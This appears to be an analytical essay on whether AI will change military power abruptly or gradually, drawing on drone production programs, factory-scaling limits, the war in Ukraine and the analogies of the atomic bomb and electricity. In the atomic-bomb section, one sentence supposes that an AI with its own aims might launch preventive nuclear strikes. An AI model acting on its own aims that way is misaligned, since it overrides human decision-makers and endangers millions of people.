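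*Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026) is an insider account of the program by Hicks and Aaron Sherman, who was her speechwriter. The Pentagon can take one to two years to confirm what commanders need and choose weapons to match, because each office waits for the one before it to finish. Replicator's staff got the offices to work in parallel, and Hicks approved the first weapons in about four months. Troops received the first of them in May 2024.

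A determined leader could speed up the paperwork, but the weapons came more slowly. At a Brookings event in August 2025, *Replicator and Beyond*, the program's former director T.S. Allen said that troops had received "hundreds" of drones by the time he left that summer, with thousands more on contract. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) repeats the figure of hundreds. The Pentagon declined to give DefenseScoop a current number for its article *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025). Hicks and Sherman believed the program was on track when they left in January 2025, but they write that they don't know whether it met its goal on time or has met it since.

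Hicks and Sherman point to money and bad luck. Congress passed the 2024 defense budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025. High winds and wildfires in California also interrupted production at AeroVironment, which makes the program's Switchblade 600 attack drone. The Wall Street Journal found problems with the weapons themselves, according to Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting*. Some were unreliable, or too expensive or slow to build in quantity. Others were unfinished or existed only as a concept when the Pentagon chose them. The Journal also found that the Pentagon struggled to find software that could command large numbers of different drones. Hicks and Sherman have an obvious reason to prefer their explanation, though both could be true.

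Defense analysts should be careful about citing Replicator as proof that production is slow, because a good part of the shortfall had little to do with factories. A very capable AI should be good at fixing unreliable designs and weak control software, which were among the causes. It might also have noticed that a weapon existed only on paper, but it could not have resolved the budget problems or put out the wildfire that also contributed to the shortfall.

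### The small drones that followed

The Pentagon moved the rest of Replicator's first phase to a new group under Special Operations Command in 2025. The Pentagon's largest current effort to buy small drones, the Drone Dominance Program, is a better test of production because it buys simpler weapons that companies already know how to make. Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into a target using video from an onboard camera. Companies compete for orders in trials called Gauntlets. The Pentagon wants more than 200,000 drones by 2027.

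The first Gauntlet ended in March 2026, and the winners had four and a half months to deliver their drones. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reports that more than five months later they had delivered 13,440 of 22,320 drones, some of which were still awaiting inspection, and only three of the 11 companies had finished. Roblin thinks a parts shortage was the likely cause. US law bars cheap Chinese components from these drones, and too few companies elsewhere make the motors, batteries, chips and sensors. Officials knew this beforehand and hoped that large orders would persuade companies to build more parts factories.

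This shortage is partly political, since China makes plenty of drone motors and Congress could let the Pentagon buy them. But China would presumably stop selling them in a war over Taiwan, when the United States would need them most.

The deliveries still amount to roughly 30,000 drones a year, far more than anything publicly known about Replicator. But the weapons are not equivalent. A Switchblade 600 costs well over $100,000, while the Marine Corps paid about $2,125 each for some 8,000 FPV drones from the startup Neros, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*. Larger machines take longer still. The Air Force plans to have 500 of the robotic aircraft meant to fight alongside crewed jets by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026).

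Official totals need careful reading. The Department of War has said it ordered 30,000 drones after the first Gauntlet, but Breaking Defense (2026) found only 20,000 on the program's own website in June. In November the Pentagon announced that it had sent more than 25,000 drones and counter-drone systems to its Middle East command during the year. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that over 24,000 of these were defenses against enemy drones and about 1,300 were attack drones.

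### What a better designer could save

The second Gauntlet, held in late summer 2026, about half a year after the first, is a small example of how quickly drone design can improve. In the first, only 24% of drones flew 10 kilometers. In the second, all 11 models that officials tested at long distance reached 15 kilometers, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). The other 12 models in the field might have done worse. Officials also called the new drones cheaper, and they plan to buy about 60,000.

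A much better designer could do more of this by using fewer parts, replacing scarce materials with common ones, finding faults in simulation before anyone builds a prototype, and arranging a factory so that machines spend less time idle. The savings could be large. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) looked for the parts that would run out first if demand for robots suddenly jumped. For humanoid robots, the scarcest were precision gearboxes, which let a small motor lift a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million a year of one important type, the planetary gearbox. A typical humanoid needs six, so the supply would be enough for at most 500,000 robots a year, if no other industry got any.

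A design that needed only three gearboxes would raise that ceiling to a million robots without any new gearbox factories. Better software can also make simpler hardware good enough. Robots with plain grippers have already done high-precision work, so many robots may not need hands with dozens of tiny motors.

But a saving like this happens only once, and then another part becomes the scarcest. Humanoids also need about four gearboxes of a second type, and the world makes 2 million of those a year. That too limits output to 500,000 robots, so to raise it the designer would have to halve the number of both types in each robot. After that, more robots would require more gearboxes, which have to be cut on machine tools that other factories make.

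Many of the remaining delays come from physical processes. The fuel in a solid rocket motor takes days to cure. A new mine or chip factory takes years to open, and ore has to travel by ship, which is slow. An AI might discover a fuel that cures faster, but someone would still have to check that it didn't crack in storage. A 1,000-hour motor test takes six weeks. Running 100 motors at once gives better data, but the test still takes six weeks.

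Factories also take time to build. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière consider six to nine months realistic for China if money is no constraint, and two years or more for most Western countries. Converting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months. Because similar factories are built so much faster in China, much of the Western delay probably comes from permits, contractors and habits, and a superintelligence with government support might remove a lot of it. Eight months would be harder to shorten, but human managers set that record and it isn't a physical limit.

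### Robot factories and the Second World War

People who expect abrupt change have a more ambitious answer, which is to let robots build the factories. Researchers at Forethought described this industrial explosion in 2025. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss three phases in which AI first directs human workers, then robots reproduce themselves without human labor, and finally machines assemble products with atomic precision. They consider whether output could eventually double every week and where natural resources would limit growth. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, is more restrained and infers from ordinary data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year.

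In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain buys and converts car factories. The scenario estimates that a tenth of American car plants might make 100,000 robots a month, and it projects a million robots and other new machines a month by mid-2028. *AI 2027* considers this plausible partly because American car companies switched to making bombers and tanks in the Second World War.

The scenario's guess that each robot needs as much factory space as a car is fair, and Denain and Rivière estimate about the same for a humanoid. But by the scenario's arithmetic, making a million robots a month would take the equivalent of every car plant in the country. If all the robots were humanoids of today's design, they would also need 24 times the world's output of planetary gearboxes. Denain and Rivière think gearbox production could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 after a surge in demand, so the quantity isn't absurd, but the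 speed at which the scenario reaches it is much harder to believe.

The wartime conversion was fast, but the military effort was already well under way when car companies stopped making civilian cars in February 1942. President Roosevelt had called for 50,000 planes a year in May 1940, 19 months before the United States entered the war, and British and French orders were already paying for new aircraft and engine plants. Chrysler began building a tank factory in 1940 and finished its first tank the following spring. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant in the spring of 1941, completed its first bombers there in late 1942, and reached a rate of one an hour only in 1944.

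Both plants were also new buildings. The car companies contributed managers, engineers, suppliers and experience with mass production, and a superintelligence could supply much of the same expertise. Part of the 19 months went to planning, which an AI might do in days, and part went to pouring concrete and making machine tools. Chrysler's first tank is good evidence that a new weapons factory can start producing within a year, while Willow Run shows how long it can take to get from a first product to full production.

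The war is also a poor guide to long-term growth in an industrial explosion, because the United States got more tanks partly by giving up cars. It moved steel, workers and electricity from one use to another, so tank production could grow far faster than the economy. A country that converted its car plants to make robots today could get the same kind of jump. Once it had converted them all, further growth would depend on how quickly mines, power stations and factories could reproduce themselves, which Binder estimates would take a year.

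### From 10,000 units a year to a million

Whether this matters in a war depends on the doubling time. Increasing production 100-fold, from 10,000 units a year to 1 million, takes log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 doublings. The last column of the table assumes that every new factory takes eight months to build, as Tesla's in Shanghai did, and that output can grow only by adding factories.

| Output doubles every | Growth in a year | Time to reach 1 million a year | Factory capacity under construction at any time |
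|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2-fold | 6.6 years | 0.6 times what already exists |
| 6 months | 4-fold | 3.3 years | 1.5 times |
| 2 months | 64-fold | 1.1 years | 15 times |

If a factory takes eight months to build and output doubles every two months, output grows 16-fold during construction. Builders must therefore be working on 15 new factories for each one in operation. If a factory takes two years to build, as in much of the West, even doubling output every six months requires the same ratio. Robots could do the construction, but most of the robots needed would not have been built yet.

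Binder's calculation supports the yearly rate for an economy that runs entirely on robots. Production of single products has grown faster in emergencies. In Denain and Rivière's wartime figures, American fighter production grew 2.8-fold a year, doubling every eight months, while production of tanks and synthetic rubber grew about 4.5-fold a year, doubling every five or six months. Production of humanoid robots has recently doubled every six months too, but the world made only about 16,000 of them in 2025, mostly for research and marketing.

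So a doubling every six months has good precedents for one product in one country, at least for a few years. The Army is counting on similar growth. It wants at least a million drones within two or three years of November 2025 and possibly half a million a year after that. Production would have to double about every seven months to get from the Drone Dominance Program's recent pace to half a million a year by late 2028.

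None of the six historical cases that Denain and Rivière examined grew fast enough to double every two months. That rate requires 64-fold growth a year, and the fastest case grew 4.65-fold. The argument for a two-month doubling is theoretical. Insects and plants can multiply within weeks, so it is physically possible for complicated machinery to reproduce quickly. But nobody has built a factory that copies itself at any speed, and those who expect one soon have to rely on what a superintelligence might invent.

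Denain and Rivière's estimates are conservative in one important way, because they assume that ordinary people run the expansion and leave out robots that build robots. Even so, they think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, the world could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 100 to 200 million drones a year achievable. Drone production starts from a larger base (16 million in 2025, mostly civilian) and doesn't need special factories, as Ukraine's workshops have shown. Someone who holds the gradual view could accept these estimates and still point out that three years is long enough for a rival to notice and respond.

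### Better AI with fewer factories

The rival may also have the manufacturing advantage. Hicks and Sherman write that the Chinese company DJI had "all but cornered" the market for small drones and many of their parts. Davidson and MacAskill ask whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance.

Suppose the country with better AI makes 100,000 drones a year and its rival makes a million, with the rival's output doubling every year. The first country would match its rival's annual production in eight months if its own output doubled every two months, in 3.3 years if it doubled every six months, and in ten years if it doubled every nine months. A modest advantage in growth would therefore help little in a short race, though a very large one would make the starting gap nearly irrelevant.

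Better drones could make up some of the difference in the meantime. If jamming stops nine in ten of the rival's drones but only one in ten of the leader's, the leader hits nine times as many targets with the same number of drones. That would nearly cancel the rival's tenfold lead in production, at least for attacks on ground targets. Numbers matter more in duels between aircraft, where the Lanchester square law may apply. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, write that large quantities of cheap, adaptable drones could let the United States deter or defeat an adversary with bigger forces. This depends on having large quantities, so better design alone would not be enough if the adversary could buy the same parts sooner and for less.

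An advantage in design is also easier to lose than an advantage in factories. The rival can capture a drone, copy its software and load it onto a million other drones, but the leader can't copy an industrial region that way. If the leader is only six months ahead in AI, the rival could have an equally good AI designer before the leader's first new factory opens. An intelligence explosion could make a six-month lead much more valuable, but until its new factories were ready, the leader would still have to fight with what it had already built or stop the rival from using its own factories.

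## The war in Ukraine as evidence for both sides

Ukraine has had to fight Russia with its existing weapons while building factories for new ones. The war is the best available test of how quickly cheap, partly automated weapons can change a battlefield. People who expect gradual change point to the front line, which barely moves, while those who expect fast change point out that Ukraine's army has reorganized itself around drones, which the country hardly made in 2022.

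### The record and who supplies it

The Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War* counts seven Ukrainian drone makers in 2022 and at least 500 in 2026. It puts their capacity at about 5,000 drones in 2022 and a projected 7 million in 2026. Other estimates for 2026 vary a lot. Early in the year, Horowitz said in *Autonomous Ukraine*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast hosted by Sierra, that he expected almost 4 million. In July, President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine was making 10 million a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). A late November article, RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*, gives an estimate of 8 to 9 million for FPV drones alone.

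The Ukrainian government asks its allies to pay for drones, so it has a reason to show that its factories can make them. In October its defense ministry announced that it had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025. The headline of Powers (2026), *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026*, misreports this announcement. The ministry was counting deliveries rather than production, and 3.7 times as many is an increase of 270%. An essay from the Hoover Institution cites a figure of 10 million drones a year but also says that Ukraine uses 9,000 a day, or about 3.3 million a year. Training, faulty drones and reserves could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

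Russian output is harder to establish. In January, a Carnegie Endowment podcast host (2026) mentioned estimates similar to the 4 million then expected for Ukraine. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reports Zelensky's claim that Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and similar weapons in 2027. Zelensky has an interest in that number too, since it strengthens his case for more air defenses.

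Drones now seem to cause most of the casualties. Ukrainian figures reported in *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (Rushton, 2026) attribute 32,739 of 46,230 serious Russian casualties in September, or about 71%, to drones. Ukrainian units film their hits and earn points for them, which they can exchange for more drones and other equipment. A government agency checks the videos, but the system still rewards units for claiming doubtful hits.

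Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, gives a much higher share. He said in an interview with Gardels in *AI & Drones* that drone units had caused 96% of Russian casualties in March 2026. Schmidt develops military drones for Ukraine through his ventures White Stork and Swift Beat, so he has a stake in the answer. The ministry counted almost 34,000 drone casualties in March, close to September's number. If Schmidt's percentage rests on that count, total Russian casualties in March were about 35,000, and the share fell from 96% to 71% by September mainly because the estimated total rose.

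Evidence from the Ukrainian side of the front points to a similar share. ISW's *Russian Drone Innovations Are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* cites a medical facility near Pokrovsk where FPV drones accounted for 70% of injuries. The figure comes from a single unnamed facility, but that facility does not earn points for the injuries it reports.

The figures for accuracy come mostly from people who fly or build the drones. Joshi, describing the work of companies that sell these systems, told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that average pilots hit their targets 15–20% of the time and elite pilots 70–75%. With AI steering the last few hundred meters, he said, the rate was above 80% after about 30 minutes of training. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports a similar rise from 10–20% to 70–80%, but adds that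 precision is not very high and that commanders may accept a strike within a "reasonable radius". It is unclear whether both rates include drones that enemy fire or jamming stopped on the way.

At a 15% hit rate, a unit needs 6.7 drones for each hit, and at 80% it needs 1.25, so a guided drone could cost more than five times as much as an unguided one and still be cheaper per hit. The savings would be large even if the true rate for guided drones were somewhat below 80%.

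Ground robots have been less important so far. *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield* (Fried, 2025) found that both armies increasingly used them, mostly to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded, and that armed robots played a marginal role. *What Drones Cannot Do* (StrategyPage, 2026) reports that in 2026 a Ukrainian naval drone landed a robot with a machine gun on a Black Sea beach. Ukraine released no further details, so it is hard to tell whether the landing was a working method or a demonstration.

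None of this has produced a breakthrough. The Kyiv Post cites analysts who say Russia lost more ground than it gained in the spring of 2026. In RFE/RL's *Ukraine War On The Cusp Of An AI Revolution*, retired US Army colonel Frank Sobchak says Russia sometimes gains just a square kilometer a day. A Ukrainian military spokesperson said in September that drones could strike anything within 20 kilometers of the front and that Russia had largely stopped attacking with tanks.

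Rushton (2026) reports in *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again* that Russian losses reached a monthly record in October 2026. Drones explain only part of this. Ukraine's 1st Azov Corps blames rigid Russian orders that prevent junior officers with deadlines from stopping failing attacks.

### Remote control, final guidance and target selection

News reports often use "AI drone" for three different arrangements.

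| Arrangement | Who chooses the target | Who steers at the end | What happens if the enemy jams the radio link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Pilot | Pilot | The drone usually misses |
| Automated final guidance | Pilot | Software | The drone can still hit a target the pilot has already marked |
| Autonomous target selection | Software | Software | The drone can still find and attack a target |

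Drones flown by remote control need no AI, but the newsletter Trench Art reports that automated final guidance spread to large numbers of FPV drones in 2025 and to longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. In June 2025, ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with such guidance still depended on an operator to identify the target. StrategyPage's *AI Drones At War In Ukraine* (2026) describes newer software that proposes targets for the operator to confirm.

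Schmidt expects armies to drop that confirmation whenever they lose contact with a drone. Otherwise it becomes useless, and he thinks every serious military will choose to let it finish the attack alone. Horowitz imagines one person overseeing perhaps 50 drones that fly the last two kilometers themselves. He suspects they may not talk to each other as a swarm would, because the enemy could jam or hack their signals.

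The Ukrainian casualty figures don't distinguish between drones that a pilot steers all the way and drones that guide themselves at the end. The 71% figure is therefore strong evidence that cheap electronics have changed the war, but much weaker evidence that AI has.

### Biddle's case for evolution

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, made the best-known argument that the war shows gradual change in *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (Military Times, 2023). He accepted that the tools were new but argued that the results were mostly familiar.

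His first piece of evidence was tank losses. Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half of their original tanks in a year and a half. Germany lost 113% of its starting number in 1943 and 122% in 1944, which was possible because it kept building more. Britain lost 98% of its tanks in four days at Amiens in 1918. Few people concluded from those losses that the tank was obsolete.

Biddle's second measure was casualties per shell. He assumed that artillery had caused 85% of Russian casualties, with drones helping to find the targets. Using the Ukrainian Defense Ministry's casualty total, he calculated about eight casualties for every 100 rounds, compared with about two in the First World War and three in the Second. He saw this as a steady rise with no sudden jump. Armies had responded to deadlier weapons by spreading out, taking cover and hiding.

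Events have weakened the first argument. Armies in 1943 lost huge numbers of tanks and kept attacking with them, whereas in 2026 Russia mostly keeps its tanks away from assaults. A low loss rate can mean that a weapon is safe, or that armies avoid using it for fear of losing it. The assumption that artillery does most of the killing is also out of date.

The second argument has held up better. Ukraine's Defense Ministry credits drones with 302,000 serious Russian casualties in the first 300 days of 2026, or about 1,000 a day. If Ukraine uses 9,000 drones a day, that is about 11 casualties per 100 drones, not far above Biddle's eight per 100 shells. If it used all 10 million drones it says it makes, the figure would be below four. The comparison is very rough because many drones have other jobs, such as shooting down enemy drones. Still, it suggests that the change comes more from how many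 drones a poor country can afford and how little training they take than from how deadly each one is.

Biddle has since applied the same reasoning to Ukraine's failed offensive of 2023. *Stephen Biddle in Foreign Affairs*, the Saltzman Institute's summary of his essay, says the best explanation is that Russia adopted an orthodox defense in depth, which attackers have always found hard to break. Drones aren't needed to explain the failure. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* says Biddle had already listed dynamite, the machine gun, the naval torpedo, the airplane, strategic bombing and the atom bomb in 2004 as inventions whose effect on war people overestimated at the time.

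Defense analysts disagree about whether the war in Ukraine has fundamentally changed warfare. A Carnegie Endowment paper (April 2026) argues that the changes in Ukraine together amount to a revolution in military affairs, meaning a structural shift in how wars are fought. The US Army War College has published arguments on both sides. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* argues that cheap drones have transformed war's character, while an article in the college's online journal War Room (2026) denies that small drones have fundamentally reshaped fighting or affected strategic outcomes.

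An essay in War on the Rocks that revises some of its authors' earlier views offers another explanation, that drones may dominate in Ukraine because the armies there are bad at maneuver. It draws a parallel with medieval cavalry, which some historians think dominated battlefields because the Roman institutions that had produced disciplined infantry were gone. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* lends some support to this explanation by crediting Ukraine's improvement in 2026 more to combining drones with infantry and artillery than to the drones themselves.

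The most convincing position lies between these. Defense.info's *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force* reports that the defense scholar Michael O'Hanlon sees a revolution in the "close fight", where soldiers can hardly move unobserved along a static 600-mile front. Such a revolution would not necessarily make a country's ships, jets and long-range missiles obsolete.

### Measures and countermeasures

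Weisiger expects every innovation to provoke a countermeasure, and the war provides plenty of examples. The United States gave Ukraine GPS-guided rockets in June 2022. By August 2023, according to Biddle, Russia routinely jammed the signal and the rockets had become much less accurate.

Both armies also jammed the radio links of FPV drones. One response was to automate the drone's final guidance, and another was to connect the drone to its pilot with a long fiber-optic cable, which can't be jammed. *Speed and Risk* (2026) quotes a Ukrainian technician who said the Ukrainians put electronics in the hollow core of the cable spool "while the Russians fill it with explosives."

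Russia's guided bombs went through a similar cycle, becoming much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming. Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) attributes the improvement to better satellite navigation. Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* reports that the success rate of the FP-1, one of Ukraine's main long-range drones, may be recovering after a long and steep decline. That assessment comes from the drone's manufacturer, Fire Point, which is not a neutral source.

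Some countermeasures against drones need no technology. On November 13, 2026, Russian troops attacked under fog. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*, reports that Ukraine's drone forces counted 437 soldiers hit that day, down from 688 the day before. But fog helps only on some days, and within ten days the same forces had counted a record number of hits.

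Weisiger's claim holds for particular weapons but is less convincing for drones as a whole. Jamming, nets and dispersal have each made drones less effective, yet after several rounds of adaptation, drones still cause most of the casualties. Countermeasures can keep a weapon from winning the war without reversing the changes it has made to how the war is fought.

### What changed quickly

On the AI side, Schmidt is the clearest advocate of reading the war as evidence of fast change. He calls it the largest revolution in military affairs in history. In Foreign Affairs' *The Dawn of Automated Warfare* (2025), he and his co-author recall that on their first visit, in September 2022, they saw an old-fashioned war of tanks, artillery and trenches. The following summer, a Ukrainian drone commander told them that a new weapon had begun to change the war.

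The growth in production is the best evidence for this reading. Going from 5,000 drones in 2022 to 7 million in 2026 means doubling every 4.6 months for four years. That is faster than American production of tanks or synthetic rubber grew in the Second World War. But Ukraine started from almost nothing, and its workshops could assemble many of the drones from Chinese parts, so it did not have to build the industry that makes the motors and chips.

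Ukraine has also used cheap weapons for tasks that once required expensive ones. In Operation Spider's Web, it smuggled drones into Russia and, by its own account, disabled about 40 strategic bombers. A Ukrainian charity that buys interceptor drones says they cost under $2,000 each and can shoot down Russia's long-range attack drones. Schmidt compares Russia's goal of launching 1,000 attack drones a day with the 600 Patriot interceptors Lockheed Martin made in a year.

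Software updates are probably the most important evidence from the war for people who expect abrupt change. Horowitz divides a weapon into a payload, a "truck" that carries it and a "brain", and thinks the brain sometimes matters far more than the truck. If an update raised the hit rate from 15% to 80%, the same drones would hit 5.3 times as many targets. A country that doubled its drone production every six months would need more than 14 months to match that gain by building more drones. An AGI that wrote better guidance software could therefore give an army a first gain within days, without waiting for new factories, provided that the army already had drones with suitable cameras and chips.

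Ukraine has made small changes in days or weeks, but a new capability took years to spread even though the country's survival was at stake. Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations says Ukrainians can get an idea onto the battlefield in days. Melcher (2026), speaking at a US–Ukraine security conference, considers this cycle of innovation the real revolution and thinks drones themselves are no more revolutionary than anti-tank missiles were. Horowitz says the case for using autonomy against jamming had been obvious for decades, yet final guidance became common on FPV drones only in 2025, three years into the full-scale invasion.

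### Whether the lessons carry over to AGI

The static front in Ukraine is weaker evidence for the gradual view than it seems. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* invokes the Red Queen effect, named after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. If both sides improve at about the same speed, the front may not move, whether they improve quickly or slowly. The war can't show what would happen if only one army improved quickly, which is the case that people who expect abrupt change have in mind.

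The history of countermeasures is slightly more informative. Russia took up to 14 months to start routinely jamming Ukraine's GPS-guided rockets. A country that slow to respond would fall far behind an opponent with AGI that introduced a new kind of weapon every two months. But Russia and Ukraine can examine each other's wreckage and buy parts from the same suppliers, and neither has ever introduced major weapons nearly that fast.

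The AI used in the war is also very limited. Software that keeps a drone pointed at a truck is weak evidence about a system that could design the drone, plan the campaign and run the factory. Better AI might find counters to jamming in an afternoon, but it could not get around a shortage of motors or explosives so easily.

A peacetime military would struggle to copy Ukraine's speed. Joshi explains that Ukraine ignores safety rules that would stop a Western company from building a warhead factory near a town, uses Chinese parts that US law forbids, accepts lower standards and has mobilized a strong software industry. Ukraine had also been fighting Russia on a smaller scale since 2014, so its rapid adaptation after the 2022 invasion built on eight years of experience. A country that reached AGI in peacetime would lack that experience, and it would also lack the urgency unless its leaders saw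 the race itself as an emergency.

Drones may also be less important in other wars. An article in Small Wars Journal points out that neither side controls the air over Ukraine, so drones do work that crewed aircraft would do for the United States. It adds that some experts attribute the share of casualties that drones cause more to shortages than to a revolution in warfare. Most FPV drones could not cross the Taiwan Strait. Horowitz expects the same methods to spread to the Pacific, but with different machines that have a much longer range.

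### What would count against each reading

The view that AI is changing military power gradually would be hard to defend if one side introduced a new AI system, broke through prepared defenses and advanced tens of kilometers before the other could respond. The AI would have to be the cause, since an army can also collapse because it runs out of soldiers. A less dramatic sign would be a software update that sharply changed the ratio of losses and kept working for a year against an opponent trying hard to stop it.

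The war would be weaker evidence for fast change if cheap decoys, smoke or nets within a few months cut the hit rate of AI-guided drones back to the 15–20% of an average pilot. It would be weaker still if one army had clearly better AI guidance for a year but gained no ground and did not improve its ratio of losses. A fall in drones' share of casualties once both armies had enough shells again would support the view that drones are mainly a substitute for artillery.

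Nobody outside the two armies can check most of this. The Ukrainian ministry has a video of every hit it counts, and Britain has signed an agreement to use Ukrainian battlefield data to develop AI drones. But videos of hits leave out the misses. To tell whether a software update had raised the hit rate, analysts would also need to know how many drones each unit launched, which ones had the update, and how many the enemy stopped.

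## Comparisons with the atomic bomb, electricity and the conquistadors

The war in Ukraine can't show what would happen if one side quickly gained a large lead in AI, so both groups also turn to history. Aschenbrenner relies on the Gulf War, but the atomic bomb, electricity and the Spanish conquest of the Americas are more common comparisons. People usually cite the bomb and the conquistadors to argue that AI will change military power abruptly, and electricity to argue that the change will be gradual.

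### The atomic bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945. Within a month it had destroyed two Japanese cities and Japan had surrendered. If superintelligence resembles the bomb, a single project will cross a clear threshold and the balance of power will shift at once.

Hendrycks and colleagues prefer the comparison with the atomic bomb. They accept that AI resembles electricity in its range of uses, but argue that comparisons with electricity, software and the printing press don't convey its danger to national security. They compare AI chips to uranium, a scarce material that governments can control.

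The argument for racing to superintelligence also depends on the comparison with the atomic bomb. According to Katzke and Futerman, the argument requires superintelligence to be "a singular development" that shifts the balance immediately, as nuclear weapons supposedly did.

For four years after it bombed Japan, the United States was the only nuclear power, but it got remarkably little from the Soviet Union. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* describes a reception in September 1945 at which Secretary of State James Byrnes told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, to stop stalling or he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket. The article calls the American monopoly a futile strategy. In 1948 the Soviet Union still blockaded West Berlin. Fear of the bomb may be one reason it did not shoot down the planes that supplied the city, but preventing an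 attack is a much smaller achievement than imposing American will on the Soviet Union.

The United States also had very few bombs. According to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), in 1946 the country had fewer than a dozen of the uranium and plutonium cores needed for bombs. It lacked teams to assemble even that many bombs, and technical problems threatened the reactor that made its plutonium. The armed forces estimated that they would need about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union. By 1949 the stockpile had grown to about 200 warheads, according to American Scientist.

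Growing from a dozen bombs to 200 in three years means doubling about every nine months. At that pace the United States would have reached 400 in 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. If the stockpile had doubled every two months, it would have grown from a dozen bombs to 400 in less than a year. The United States began with a complete lead in knowledge, but it produced bombs too slowly to exploit that lead.

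People who expect abrupt change can answer that the United States hardly tried to exploit its atomic monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. A government more ruthless than Truman's might have agreed, and so might an AI with its own aims. The estimate of 400 bombs may also have been too high, since a government could surrender after losing its capital. But the Soviet Union might not have surrendered so easily, having just survived a war that killed more than 20 million of its people.

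The American monopoly on the atomic bomb ended on August 29, 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first one. In a talk for the Carnegie Council (2010), the historian Michael Gordin argued that spies contributed less to the Soviet bomb than people tend to think. They supplied about 1,000 pages of useful material, including a crucial warning that the simplest bomb design would not work with plutonium. But the United States had published an official history of its project six days after Hiroshima, and Soviet scientists could find much of what they needed there or in other public sources. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the Americans had not known when they began.

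The bottleneck in building the atomic bomb was uranium. General Leslie Groves, who directed the American project, secretly bought up 97% of the world's known deposits. But uranium turned out to be far more common than anyone knew in 1945, and the American monopoly on the bomb did not last. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to keep a lead in AI by controlling chips, though it is not conclusive, because advanced chips have to be manufactured and a rival cannot find an undiscovered supply of them.

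The comparison with the bomb fails most clearly after the breakthrough, because a bomb can't design a better bomb or speed up its own production. If superintelligence could do both, its first owner might achieve more in four years than the United States did with its monopoly. The American case is therefore good evidence that being the only country with a revolutionary weapon isn't enough, but it is weaker evidence about a technology that accelerates its own production.

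### Electricity

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) makes the most careful argument for the slower comparison, electricity. Jeffrey Ding is a political scientist. Allan Dafoe directed a research center on AI governance and later joined Google DeepMind, so the comparison appeals to some people in AI as well as in defense.

Ding and Dafoe, like Horowitz, treat AI as a general-purpose technology. They argue that such a technology delivers its full benefits only when other technologies change along with it. In the standard example, replacing a factory's steam engine with one large electric motor saved very little energy. The large gains came when owners rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor. The first industrial dynamo dates from the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s.

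The same thing happened in armed forces, according to Ding and Dafoe. Electricity improved searchlights, signaling, gunnery and submarines, and it let factories make more weapons. Together these gains transformed militaries, but none was decisive on its own. The table gives some of their dates.

| Use of electricity | First equipped | First used in war | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval radio | 1900 (Britain) | 1904–05 | 1914 (Britain) |
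| Aircraft radio | 1916–18 | First World War, very ineffectively | 1938 (Germany) |
| Electric firing of naval guns | Early 1870s (Britain) | First World War | 1914 (half the British battle fleet) |

Organizational resistance caused some of the delay. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority. Radio let headquarters give orders to captains at sea, who had previously made their own decisions.

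Ding and Dafoe test their theory by comparing electricity with the submarine, a narrower invention. The first modern submarine appeared in 1900, and all the leading navies had substantial fleets by 1913. They consider this much faster than electrification. But naval radio took almost the same time, 14 years, to go from its first use in the British fleet to a patchy global network. Radio looks slow because they count from 1888, when Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves. Submarines with electric motors date from the mid-1880s, so counting from then would make submarines look slow too.

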